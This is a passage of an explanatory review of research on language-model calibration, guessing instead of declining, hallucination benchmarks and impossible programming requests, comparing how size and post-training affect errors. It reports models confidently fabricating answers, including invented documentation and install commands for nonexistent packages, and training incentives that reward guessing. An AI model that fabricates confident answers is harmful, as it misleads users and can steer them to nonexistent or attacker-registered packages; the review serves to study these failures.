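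Each model ranks its own answers, and a stronger model's errors are mostly on harder questions, so they may be harder to spot than a small model's. Hron and colleagues also raised this possibility in their work on error detectors. Two models with equal ranking scores may therefore not be equally good at judging the same answers, but a user who switches to the larger one still can't count on a better warning of which answers are wrong.

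Other comparisons mostly find a modest benefit from size. Xia and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which larger models were better calibrated. In their own tests of 11 models, the improvement was weaker and depended on how they measured confidence. More recently, *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports that larger models are often better at separating true from false statements, but that Gemma 4 E4B beat the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model.

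The choice of measure and task explains much of the disagreement. Averaged over all their models, Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence had a calibration error of 15 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 61 points on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The ranking scores were almost the same on both, at 0.64 and 0.66. Studies that report only one of these measures could therefore disagree about how much the task matters.

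Token probabilities ranked answers better than stated percentages did. When the models judged whether their own answers were true, the probability they assigned to "true" gave ranking scores of 0.73 on SciQ and 0.80 on PopQA. Models evidently contain some information about their errors that their stated percentages leave out.

### Good calibration in base models, and what post-training did to it

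Early research on this kind of self-knowledge was encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced the method of asking a model whether its own answer is true. By 2023 there was good evidence that base models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended this to questions without answer options. They asked a model each question many times, grouped its answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated on four sets of questions when they replied with a word or a sentence.

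A small model can be calibrated in this sense without knowing much. If it lacks a fact, its answers vary and no group of matching answers is large, so its confidence is low. Size helps a model know more facts, but a model doesn't have to be large for its confidence to match its accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on how base models learn. If a model gives its top answers 70% of the probability but is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from those answers would improve its predictions of the training text. Training should already have made this shift if it is easy to learn. To make it, the model must be able to predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. This is harder when the answer depends on several reasoning steps it has yet to generate, and base models were less reliably calibrated when they reasoned first.

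Post-training no longer rewards a model only for predicting text, so this argument stops applying. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically damaged calibration. Simpler post-training can also damage it. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that calibration improved with longer training on large, varied text but usually got worse with longer training on example instructions. The damage was greatest with a set whose examples were similar in content and format.

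*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes the same shift towards overconfidence in several open models, whichever instruction data their developers used. Label smoothing, a change to training that discourages a model from putting all its probability on the example answer, is a partial remedy. It reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The overconfidence therefore results from how developers train models, and they can reduce it without making the models larger.

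### Calibration in stronger models in 2026

Several strong models were still far too confident in their answers about obscure facts in 2026. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok-3 and GPT-oss-120b, to answer questions and state their confidence. On SimpleQA, their calibration errors ranged from 49 to 84 points. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, the larger models' calibration errors were close to zero.

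Wu and colleagues also devised a score that penalizes confident errors heavily. For a stated confidence s, as a fraction, a right answer scores s and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.90 and a wrong one scores −1.40. At 99%, a wrong answer scores −3.62. The score represents how useful the stated confidence would be to people with different tolerances for error, each of whom accepts an answer only if the confidence is high enough for them. Ignoring every answer would score zero.

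Larger and more accurate models generally scored higher, but all 12 scored below zero on SimpleQA. On average, people would have done worse by relying on the models' stated confidence than by ignoring the models.

The leading companies have released stronger models since that study appeared in April 2026, and its results may not hold for them. If the newer models answer such questions more accurately, their calibration error has probably fallen even if their confidence has not changed. A ranking score would show whether their confidence now better distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

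### Entropy calibration in long texts

Long texts raise a different calibration problem because each word a model generates becomes part of the input for the next. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies how a model's uncertainty changes as it writes.

They compared two quantities. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged here over text the model generates itself. Log loss measures how surprising the model finds the real next tokens in human text. A model is entropy calibrated when the two are equal, so that it is as uncertain about its own text as its performance on human text warrants. (Semantic entropy, despite its name, is something else: a measure of disagreement in meaning among repeated answers.)

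Base models start near this balance, but their entropy rises as the text gets longer. Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words are responsible. Occasionally a model generates a word that appeared only once in its training data. It then has little basis for predicting what comes next, so its predictions become less certain, which makes another rare word more likely.

More training data helps slowly because it also brings in new rare words. Suppose the word ranked i in frequency appears in proportion to 1/i^α. After training on m words, the chance of generating a word seen only once is proportional to

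m^(1/α − 1)

For a collection of human-written stories, α was about 1.11, which gives an exponent of about −0.10. Ten times as much data would then leave 79% of the error (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). Cutting the error to a tenth would take 10¹⁰ times as much data, since (10¹⁰)^(−0.10) = 1/10.

That figure comes from a simplified theory, but measurements on base models with up to 72 billion parameters also showed slow improvement. Cao and colleagues fitted the error as a power of model size, assuming that data would grow in proportion. On stories and Wikipedia articles, the exponent was about zero for the older Llama 2 and Pythia families and about −0.13 for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. At −0.13, cutting the error tenfold would take a model about 50 million times larger. For computer code, which has fewer rare words, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same reduction would take a model roughly 2,000 times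 larger.

None of this measures whether the text is true. A model whose entropy exactly matches its log loss could still write a steady, coherent biography full of wrong dates. The result is relevant to factual errors mainly because it shows that one kind of error, which builds up over a long text, hardly shrinks as models grow.

Chatbot users rarely see the incoherence, because developers suppress it in other ways. They can make the model choose likely words more often, and post-training has a similar effect. Both lower entropy but make the model worse at predicting the full variety of human writing. In the largest post-trained models that Cao and colleagues tested, entropy had fallen below log loss, so these models were too certain about their own text.

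## Guessing instead of declining to answer

A model that never learned someone's birthday can avoid a factual error by saying it doesn't know. Many models guess instead, more because of how they are trained than because of their size. Kalai and colleagues argue that learning to predict text pushes a base model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, and that post-training often fails to undo this because most tests give no credit for declining to answer. A later version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

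### Birthdays that appear only once

Suppose a training collection contains 1,000 correct statements of people's birthdays. Eight hundred are about 100 famous people, with eight statements for each person. The other 200 are each about a different person, whose birthday appears nowhere else in the collection.

If we remove one statement at random and train a model on the other 999, there is a 20% chance that the removed statement was the only one about that person. In that case, the birthday is missing from the training data and the model can't work it out. If it fills in a date anyway, it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. It will therefore complete the removed statement wrongly about 20% × 364/365 = 19.9% of the time, even if it correctly reproduces every birthday in its training data. The same rate applies to new statements from the same source, since the removed statement stands in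 for any of them.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a general version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. For facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The model may remember those facts perfectly well, but they matter because training data with many one-off facts probably lacks many others.

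Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to models that can decline, by comparing the task of writing statements with the task of judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and the other half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take it: mark a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. If this procedure marks a fraction m of the statements wrongly, then

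error rate when writing ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

V is the number of true statements and E the number of false ones. Each true birthday has 364 false alternatives, so V/E is about 0.003. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it marks as true and the total probability of those same statements in the training text. If δ is near zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the birthday test must make errors in at least 19.7% of what it writes.

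Neither bound includes the number of parameters. For a given training text, the floor is the same for models of any size, and a larger model can only get closer to it. Real models are often far above the floor because they also lack many facts that their training data mentions several times. Adding text lowers the floor only if the new text repeats old facts more than it introduces new ones.

The argument assumes that the training text contains no false statements, that new questions resemble that text, and that the model is calibrated. False statements in the training text should raise the error rate, and someone who asks mostly about obscure people will see more errors than the bound suggests. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration is normal after base training. An uncalibrated model could avoid all errors by replying "I don't know" to everything or by only repeating its training text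 word for word. Both kinds of model are poor at predicting new text, so base training would not produce them. Post-training could produce a model much closer to the one that always replies "I don't know", so the bound does not apply directly to chatbots.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a declined question. A model that guesses at 10,000 unknown birthdays will therefore score about 27 points more than one that declines them all. Developers who choose training methods by test score will tend to choose ones that encourage guessing, even if nobody wants a model that guesses.

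The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold t, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p − t, so answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that answers when it is 90% likely to be right scores 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 on average. At 75% it averages 0, and at 60% it averages −0.60.

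The SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini show how much the choice of penalty matters. These are the points each would score per hundred questions, calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues give:

| Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A model that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | −51 | −4 | 0 |
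| 3 (t = 0.75) | −201 | −56 | 0 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order of the two models. With a penalty of a full point, both do worse than a model that never answers. That comparison is a little unfair, because neither model was told about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state it, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

A penalty also can't help a model that can't estimate how likely it is to be right. In the studies of stated confidence, several models gave 80–90% confidence for nearly every answer. With t = 0.75, such a model would still answer nearly every question. Kalai and colleagues are optimistic about fixing this, arguing that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

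### Objections to the scoring explanation

Test scores influence a model through developers' decisions, which outsiders rarely see. The scores do not train the model, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A new scoring rule would also leave some causes of guessing in place.

Human preference is probably the most important reason models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones. A reward model, the program that learns to imitate those ratings, picks up the same preference and can give an invented answer a higher reward than an honest "I don't know". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters also prefer answers that agree with them. If these preferences cause much of the guessing, developers would have to change how they collect ratings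 as well as which tests they report.

Imitation may also contribute. In Naboulsi's experiment, much of the rise in fabricated citations came while the models were learning to copy example answers, before training began to reward good scores.

Xu and colleagues (2024) raise a more pessimistic objection, with a proof that *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also describes. They treat the truth as a computable function, count any mismatch between that function and a model's output as a hallucination, and prove that every language model hallucinates on some input. This is compatible with the claim by Kalai and colleagues that factual errors are not inevitable because a model can always decline to answer. Declining a question that has an answer counts as a hallucination under Xu and colleagues' definition, but few people would call it a false statement. The proof rules out a model that knows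 everything, but it still allows one that rarely asserts what it doesn't know.

### AA-Omniscience and model size

AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

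Jackson and colleagues gave the models no search tools and told them that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer, but the models still guessed. The grading is fairly generous to hedged replies. For example, a model that said it didn't know who devised a certain thought experiment, but that it might have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, would count as declining, although Ginet is correct. The team also tested the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult, so error rates on everyday questions should be much lower.

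At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models got more questions right than wrong. The table shows four of the models. The column of wrong answers is calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% |

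Jackson and colleagues also plotted the results of open models against their total parameters. Accuracy rose clearly with size, and Artificial Analysis (2026) still described that relationship as strong seven months later. But the hallucination rate did not fall consistently with size. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a higher net score than some larger models. Jackson and colleagues note in their launch article that Llama 3.1 405B beat the larger and more accurate Kimi K2 models because it guessed on only 51% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

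These models come from many developers with different post-training, so size may have a modest effect that the plots don't show. If it does, the effect is small enough for differences in training to hide it.

Version 1.1 replaced the original test in October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis dropped the easy questions, removed the 600 it had made public, corrected faulty ones, added new ones and switched to a different grading model. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

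On Artificial Analysis's page for the new version, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%). The rankings predate the models that OpenAI and Google released in mid-November. The rest of this table is derived from the published accuracies, hallucination rates and net scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
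|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49% | 2–4% | at least 49% | 4% | at most 46 |

Argon got at most about 49% of the questions right. With its hallucination rate of 4%, a higher accuracy would have placed it among the top three net scores. It is not among them, and the third highest is Fable 5.1's 46.

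The model with the most knowledge is therefore not the one with the fewest guesses. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gets at least 19 more right than Argon, but also about 18 to 20 more wrong. Carbon's accuracy is between the two, and it makes nearly as few errors as Argon. Carbon is a better choice than Fable 5.1 if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

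### Do models guess more as they learn more?

The best-known evidence that larger models guess more instead of declining to answer comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The study tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and sorted their replies into correct, avoidant and incorrect. The larger and more heavily post-trained models gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, but often gave plausible wrong answers instead.

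This finding is historically important because it described a real trend up to GPT-4, but it is weaker evidence about size because many of the comparisons changed the post-training as well as the number of parameters. "Avoidance" by an early base model could also mean that it produced text that didn't address the question, which is hardly evidence that it could detect when it lacked the answer. Later results from AA-Omniscience show no steady rise in guessing with size, and some of the most knowledgeable models of 2026 guess much less than their predecessors.

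There is still reason to expect some connection. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline to answer, while a model with a little knowledge has to assess whether it is enough. The questions that a knowledgeable model still misses may mostly be ones where its knowledge is partial, and so be harder to recognise as unknown.

The hallucination rate is the share of missed questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining, so it can rise simply because the model misses fewer questions. On the original AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Fable 5 therefore gave wrong answers to 22.0% of all questions. If Fable 5.1 had only learned the answers to some questions that Fable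 5 declined, its wrong answers would still have been 22.0% of all questions, but its hallucination rate would have been 67.1%. The smaller denominator therefore explains at most 3.5 points of the 9-point rise. The rest comes from additional wrong answers, which rose to 23.8% of all questions. Right and wrong answers both increased by 1.8 points, so the net score stayed level.

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.1 Opus, two models from the same company, show a similar result over a wider range. Per hundred questions, Opus gave 20 more right answers than Haiku, but also about 9 more wrong ones. Its hallucination rate was 48%. The rate would have been 34% if the only difference had been that Opus correctly answered 20 of the questions per hundred that Haiku declined.

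These extra errors would be expected if the model half-knows more things, but also if Anthropic trained one model to answer more readily than the other. To decide between these explanations, one would have to compare both models on only the questions that neither gets right, ideally with identical post-training. Greater knowledge doesn't always lead to frequent guessing, though. Gemini 4 Carbon gets well over half of a very hard test right and still guesses on only about one in nine of the questions it doesn't get right.

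### Releases that cut guessing

Twice in 2026, a developer's new model guessed far less often than its predecessor while answering about as many questions correctly, or more. All the figures below are from the original version of AA-Omniscience.

| Older → newer model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% → 50% | 56% → 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 92% → 51% | up 4 points |

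For the Gemini pair, the rates come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) and the accuracies from a later Artificial Analysis ranking. Together they imply that wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to about 23%, while right answers fell by about one per hundred questions. Google doesn't disclose the models' sizes, but it charged the same price for both and their accuracy barely differed. The drop in wrong answers is therefore much more likely to come from a change in post-training than from a change in size.

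Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the gain in accuracy between the two OpenAI models, but not the accuracy of either. Still, the two hallucination rates imply that wrong answers fell by about half, whatever the starting accuracy. Although accuracy rose, Astra may have lost some lucky guesses by declining to answer and made up for them with new knowledge.

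OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, far below 51%, and was later changed to give a different rate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimates, and that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. Noise of that size could double a rate of 4.2% but hardly matters for a rate of 51%. The two figures are so far apart that they must measure different things, and neither is Astra's error rate in ordinary use.

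### What declining costs

A model loses few correct answers by declining to answer when nearly all the guesses it would have made are wrong. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave only 2 fewer right answers per hundred questions than o4-mini, but 49 fewer wrong ones. The tradeoff in the Gemini figures is similarly good.

Declining to answer can lose users many more right answers. If Li is right that Claude Opus lost accuracy between versions 4.6 and 4.8 because it declined more often, users lost nearly 12 right answers per hundred questions. A model that declined every question would have scored a net 0 on AA-Omniscience, ranking fourth of the 36 models at the benchmark's launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

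Declining to answer is also less of a loss when the user or the model can look up the answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku may suit these cases, because it has relatively little factual knowledge but often detects when it needs a search tool.

The scoring that developers compete on has begun to change, though not exactly as Kalai and colleagues recommend. They argued that separate hallucination tests would have little effect while the main rankings still rewarded guessing. By February 2026, Artificial Analysis had included AA-Omniscience in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on the test now makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. With these weights, a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate improves its expected score by answering rather than declining only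 if it is more than about two-thirds sure.

Under this formula, a very accurate model can lower its total score on the index by correctly answering a question it used to decline. Suppose a model gets 2,040 of the 3,000 questions right and 672 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 70%, because 672 is 70% of the 960 questions it missed. If it then correctly answers one question it used to decline, its accuracy rises by 0.033 points, but its hallucination rate rises by 0.073 points, because the same 672 errors are now a share of 959 missed questions. With the index's weights, its total score falls slightly. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer, as in the net score, avoids this problem.

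Google's and OpenAI's models guess less than they did, which fits the theory that developers respond to such rankings, but the timing doesn't prove it. OpenAI had already made gpt-5-thinking-mini much more cautious than o4-mini in 2025, before AA-Omniscience existed.

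## Questions with no answer and things that do not exist

Some questions have no correct direct answer, such as what happened when Nietzsche met Watt, because the meeting never took place. A model that guesses an unknown birthday might be right by luck, but on these questions it can avoid an error only by pointing out the problem or declining to answer. Larger models seem to get better at noticing problems they can work out by reasoning, but they improve much less at noticing that a named thing does not exist.

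These errors come from overconfident extrapolation. A model learns what usually follows a certain kind of request and continues the pattern even where no true answer exists. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 671 billion parameters, how to load settings with "dotenv-vault-lite", a nonexistent JavaScript package (ready-made code that programmers download and install). The model wrote an install command, usage examples, a list of options and a security tip, like those in a real package's documentation.

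Li and Gu (2026) argue in *AbstentionOPSD* that post-training strengthens this habit because it mostly rewards final answers to problems that have solutions. Grading that rewards guesses also encourages it.

### Contradictions and absences

Some impossible requests contain a contradiction. One of Dasu and colleagues' prompts asks for a program that counts exactly how many different items appear in a stream of data, using a fixed amount of memory. The program would have to remember which items it had already seen, so its memory would have to grow. A model can work this out from the request. Careful reading is also enough to reveal that a problem is missing information. A model that has stored both men's dates can also find the contradiction in the question about Nietzsche and Watt.

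Reasoning alone can't reveal that a software package doesn't exist. Another prompt asks for the package "express-fastrouter" from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The name sounds right and the package would be useful, but nobody had published it. Nothing about the request is contradictory, and someone could publish such a package tomorrow, so the model has to know what the registry contains or look it up. In January 2025 npm had nearly 3.4 million packages, according to *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025).

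Training text probably helps more with contradictions than with things that don't exist. Computer science textbooks explain why certain programs are impossible, but hardly anyone writes that the npm package express-fastrouter doesn't exist. A model could infer that an unfamiliar name is invented. That works for capital cities, but most real npm packages are probably as unfamiliar to the model as an invented one.

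A model can also be too quick to deny that something exists. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked 27 models about things added to the game Minecraft after March 2025. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides (the answer is 4). Llama 3.3 70B said 8. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on and older pages from the game's wiki to consult, replied that the item did not exist and so would provide 0. Gemma 4 31B, which also had older pages, said they did not contain the answer.

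Larger models answered more answerable questions correctly, but they were not significantly more likely to acknowledge when they lacked an answer. When the models had no documents to consult, thinking made 8 of 13 significantly less likely to acknowledge that they lacked an answer, and their replies shifted towards denying that the thing existed. The result for thinking changes if a denial counts as abstention. Thakur and colleagues treat denial as an error because a model can't know what has appeared since its training. For an unfamiliar package, the safest reply is probably that the model doesn't recognise the name and the user should check the registry.

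### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of unanswerable questions. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions cover six situations: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the facts may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks necessary information, or the user's intent is unclear. For example, someone might ask how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The team made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in standard mathematics and science problems.

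Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each reply was an abstention. A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed enough doubt, asked for the missing information or corrected a false premise, even if it then answered a corrected version of the question. These judgements matched human labels 88% of the time.

In this table, "correct abstention" is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, averaged over the datasets. The accuracy column covers answerable questions.

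| Model | Correct abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 66% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 64% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 68% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 66% | 78% |
| The same model after training for reasoning (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 71% | 75% |
| The same model after training for reasoning (s1.1) | 43% | 80% |

Making Llama 3.1 about 50 times larger added only 2 points, which is too little to mean much when the judge is wrong about one reply in eight. Results also differed greatly between the datasets in the average. The more accurate models abstained more often on mathematics problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training.

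Training for reasoning had a much larger effect. It lowered correct abstention by 20 points in one model and 28 in the other, while accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Giving s1.1 a larger reasoning budget improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

The flat result for Llama 3.1 doesn't hold for every post-training recipe. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, which applies a different recipe to the same base models. After the final stage of post-training, the 8-billion-parameter version abstained correctly on 51% of questions and the 70-billion-parameter version on 66%. Part of the benchmark resembles Tülu's training data, so the larger model may have learned more from that data. Even so, whether size helps seems to depend on what the model learns in post-training.

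### Why some studies find that size helps

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, report that larger models of the same family abstained more often on competition mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition. Correct abstention rose from 21% to 37% between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of R1-Distill-Qwen, and from 47% to 54% between Qwen3 8B and 14B. On a set of easier word problems, the gains were only about 2 percentage points.

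This test favours larger models because careful reasoning can reveal that the problems are faulty, and because the prompt included instructions to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. Kirichenko and colleagues gave no such instruction in their main comparison. When they added one, the models abstained more often.

Li and Gu's results suggest that the prompt's instructions explain much of the disagreement. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on the same 404 unanswerable questions, with and without two sentences telling the model to answer if it could and abstain if it couldn't.

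| Qwen3 model | Correct abstention, no instruction | Correct abstention, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 53.5% | 69.6% |
| 4 billion | 47.0% | 74.8% |
| 8 billion | 47.8% | 78.7% |

The smallest model did best without the instruction, but with it, abstention rose steadily with size. The larger models were apparently better at recognising a faulty question but did not act on this unless told to. These results cover only one model family over a narrow range of sizes, but they fit both the flat result for Llama 3.1 and the gains that Liu and colleagues found.

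Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence that models often recognise the fault. They interrupted models that had been reasoning in circles and asked for an immediate answer. For more than half of these questions, the model correctly declined to answer during at least one interruption. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier using the models' internal activations could also separate answerable from unanswerable questions, in most cases with more than 80% accuracy.

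Results for models that also process images are less consistent. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models video of a home and asked them questions such as what was on the white cabinet, when the home had several white cabinets. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL correctly abstained on 24% of the questions. This rose to 34% for the 8-billion version, then fell to 31% for the 32-billion version. People correctly abstained on 91%.

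Some current commercial models have trouble recognising when an answer is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. The models abstained only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points more often after the change, and the increase was statistically significant for just two of them. Their abstention rates when the correct option was available varied far more, from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. A high abstention rate may therefore reflect general caution and be weak evidence that a model can tell which questions have no answer.

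### Impossible programming requests

Dasu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of contradictions and absences. They wrote 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy, in six programming languages, and 91 similar requests that code could satisfy. The solvable requests would expose a model that simply refused everything. The impossible ones fall into three groups:

- Theoretical impossibilities, such as the exact count in fixed memory.
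- Plausible nonexistent software, including packages, compiler options and language features that sound real.
- Misspelled package names, packages requested in the wrong language, altered versions of classic problems, and some open tasks.

Seventeen open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters received all the requests. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the 6,137 replies, and its grades matched human labels on 94% of a sample. A reply that warned that the task was impossible but supplied the code anyway counted as an error.

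The models made errors on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. They answered the other 15% legitimately, for example with code that used the correct spelling of a misspelled package name. Only one of their 1,547 replies to solvable requests was a refusal.

This table shows the error rate for models of different sizes.

| Request | Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 14–32 billion (8 models) | 80 billion or more (5 models) |
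|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible nonexistent software | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| npm and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Misspellings and related requests | 34% | 10% | 13% |

Errors on theoretical impossibilities fell by more than half, but the largest models still invented details for most of the nonexistent software. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, invented details for all 22 nonexistent npm and Rust packages.

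Even the modest improvement on nonexistent software between the second and third columns comes from one model, MiniMax-M3, which has 428 billion parameters and made errors on only 31% of these requests. The other four large models had an average error rate of about 69%, almost the same as the mid-sized models. On npm and Rust packages alone, their average was about 94%, slightly worse than the mid-sized models. But MiniMax-M3 also failed to answer 28 of the 361 requests, including 8 solvable ones, because it used its entire output limit on reasoning.

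The cleanest comparison is between gpt-oss 20B and 120B, which share a training recipe. Both made errors on 46% of all impossible requests. For nonexistent software, the error rate was 79% for the smaller model and 80% for the larger one. For theoretical impossibilities, the rates were 30% and 26%, a difference of about five requests.

This pair supports the finding that size does little to reduce errors on absences, but it only weakly supports the claim that size reduces errors on contradictions. The four smallest models in the study date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so better training may explain part of the fall from 84% to 32%. Dasu and colleagues also ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters in compressed form, which may have made them less accurate. Size probably still has some effect, because the overall error rate fell from 69% to 37% between the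 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, both from 2024 and both compressed.

The group of theoretical impossibilities is also mixed, containing both contradictions and algorithms that merely don't exist, such as the invented "Zeta-Gradient BFS".

Models failed to catch misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time, but missed fictional npm packages 94% of the time. A misspelling closely resembles a name the model has stored, so the model can recognise the intended package and correct the name, but a fictional name corresponds to no real package. Wording also mattered, with error rates of 64% when the prompt presented the task as writing internal documentation and 43% when it came from someone learning the language.

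### Who supplies the package name

Krishna and colleagues found that larger models invented fewer packages, which seems to contradict these results. The main difference is that most of their prompts described a task, such as parsing XML quickly, and let the model choose a package, rather than naming a false one. As with references, the model can suggest one it has stored, and a larger model has stored more real packages, so it is more likely to have a suitable one.

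When a prompt names a package that doesn't exist, a model's greater knowledge of real packages helps only if the model also detects that the name isn't among them. Krishna and colleagues included a few such prompts, and the models produced made-up package names nearly twice as often on these as on other prompts.

Across the study's 11 models, larger ones tended to invent packages less often, but Llama 3.1 70B did so in 23% of replies and the 8-billion-parameter version in 15%. Post-training also had a large effect. Nemotron, which NVIDIA made by training the 70-billion-parameter model further, invented packages in 1.8% of replies.

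Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) lets us compare the two situations for one model, DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov gave five recent models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they mentioned against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figure was 4.8% overall and 2.9% in JavaScript. When Dasu and colleagues gave the same model 12 fictional npm names, it accepted all of them. The gap is large, although the percentages aren't strictly comparable because one counts package mentions and the other counts requests.

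Models suggest nonexistent packages on their own less often than they did in 2024, at least in the case of open models. In an earlier study that Churilov repeated, the average rates were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, did about as well as the commercial ones. Size probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is presumably larger.

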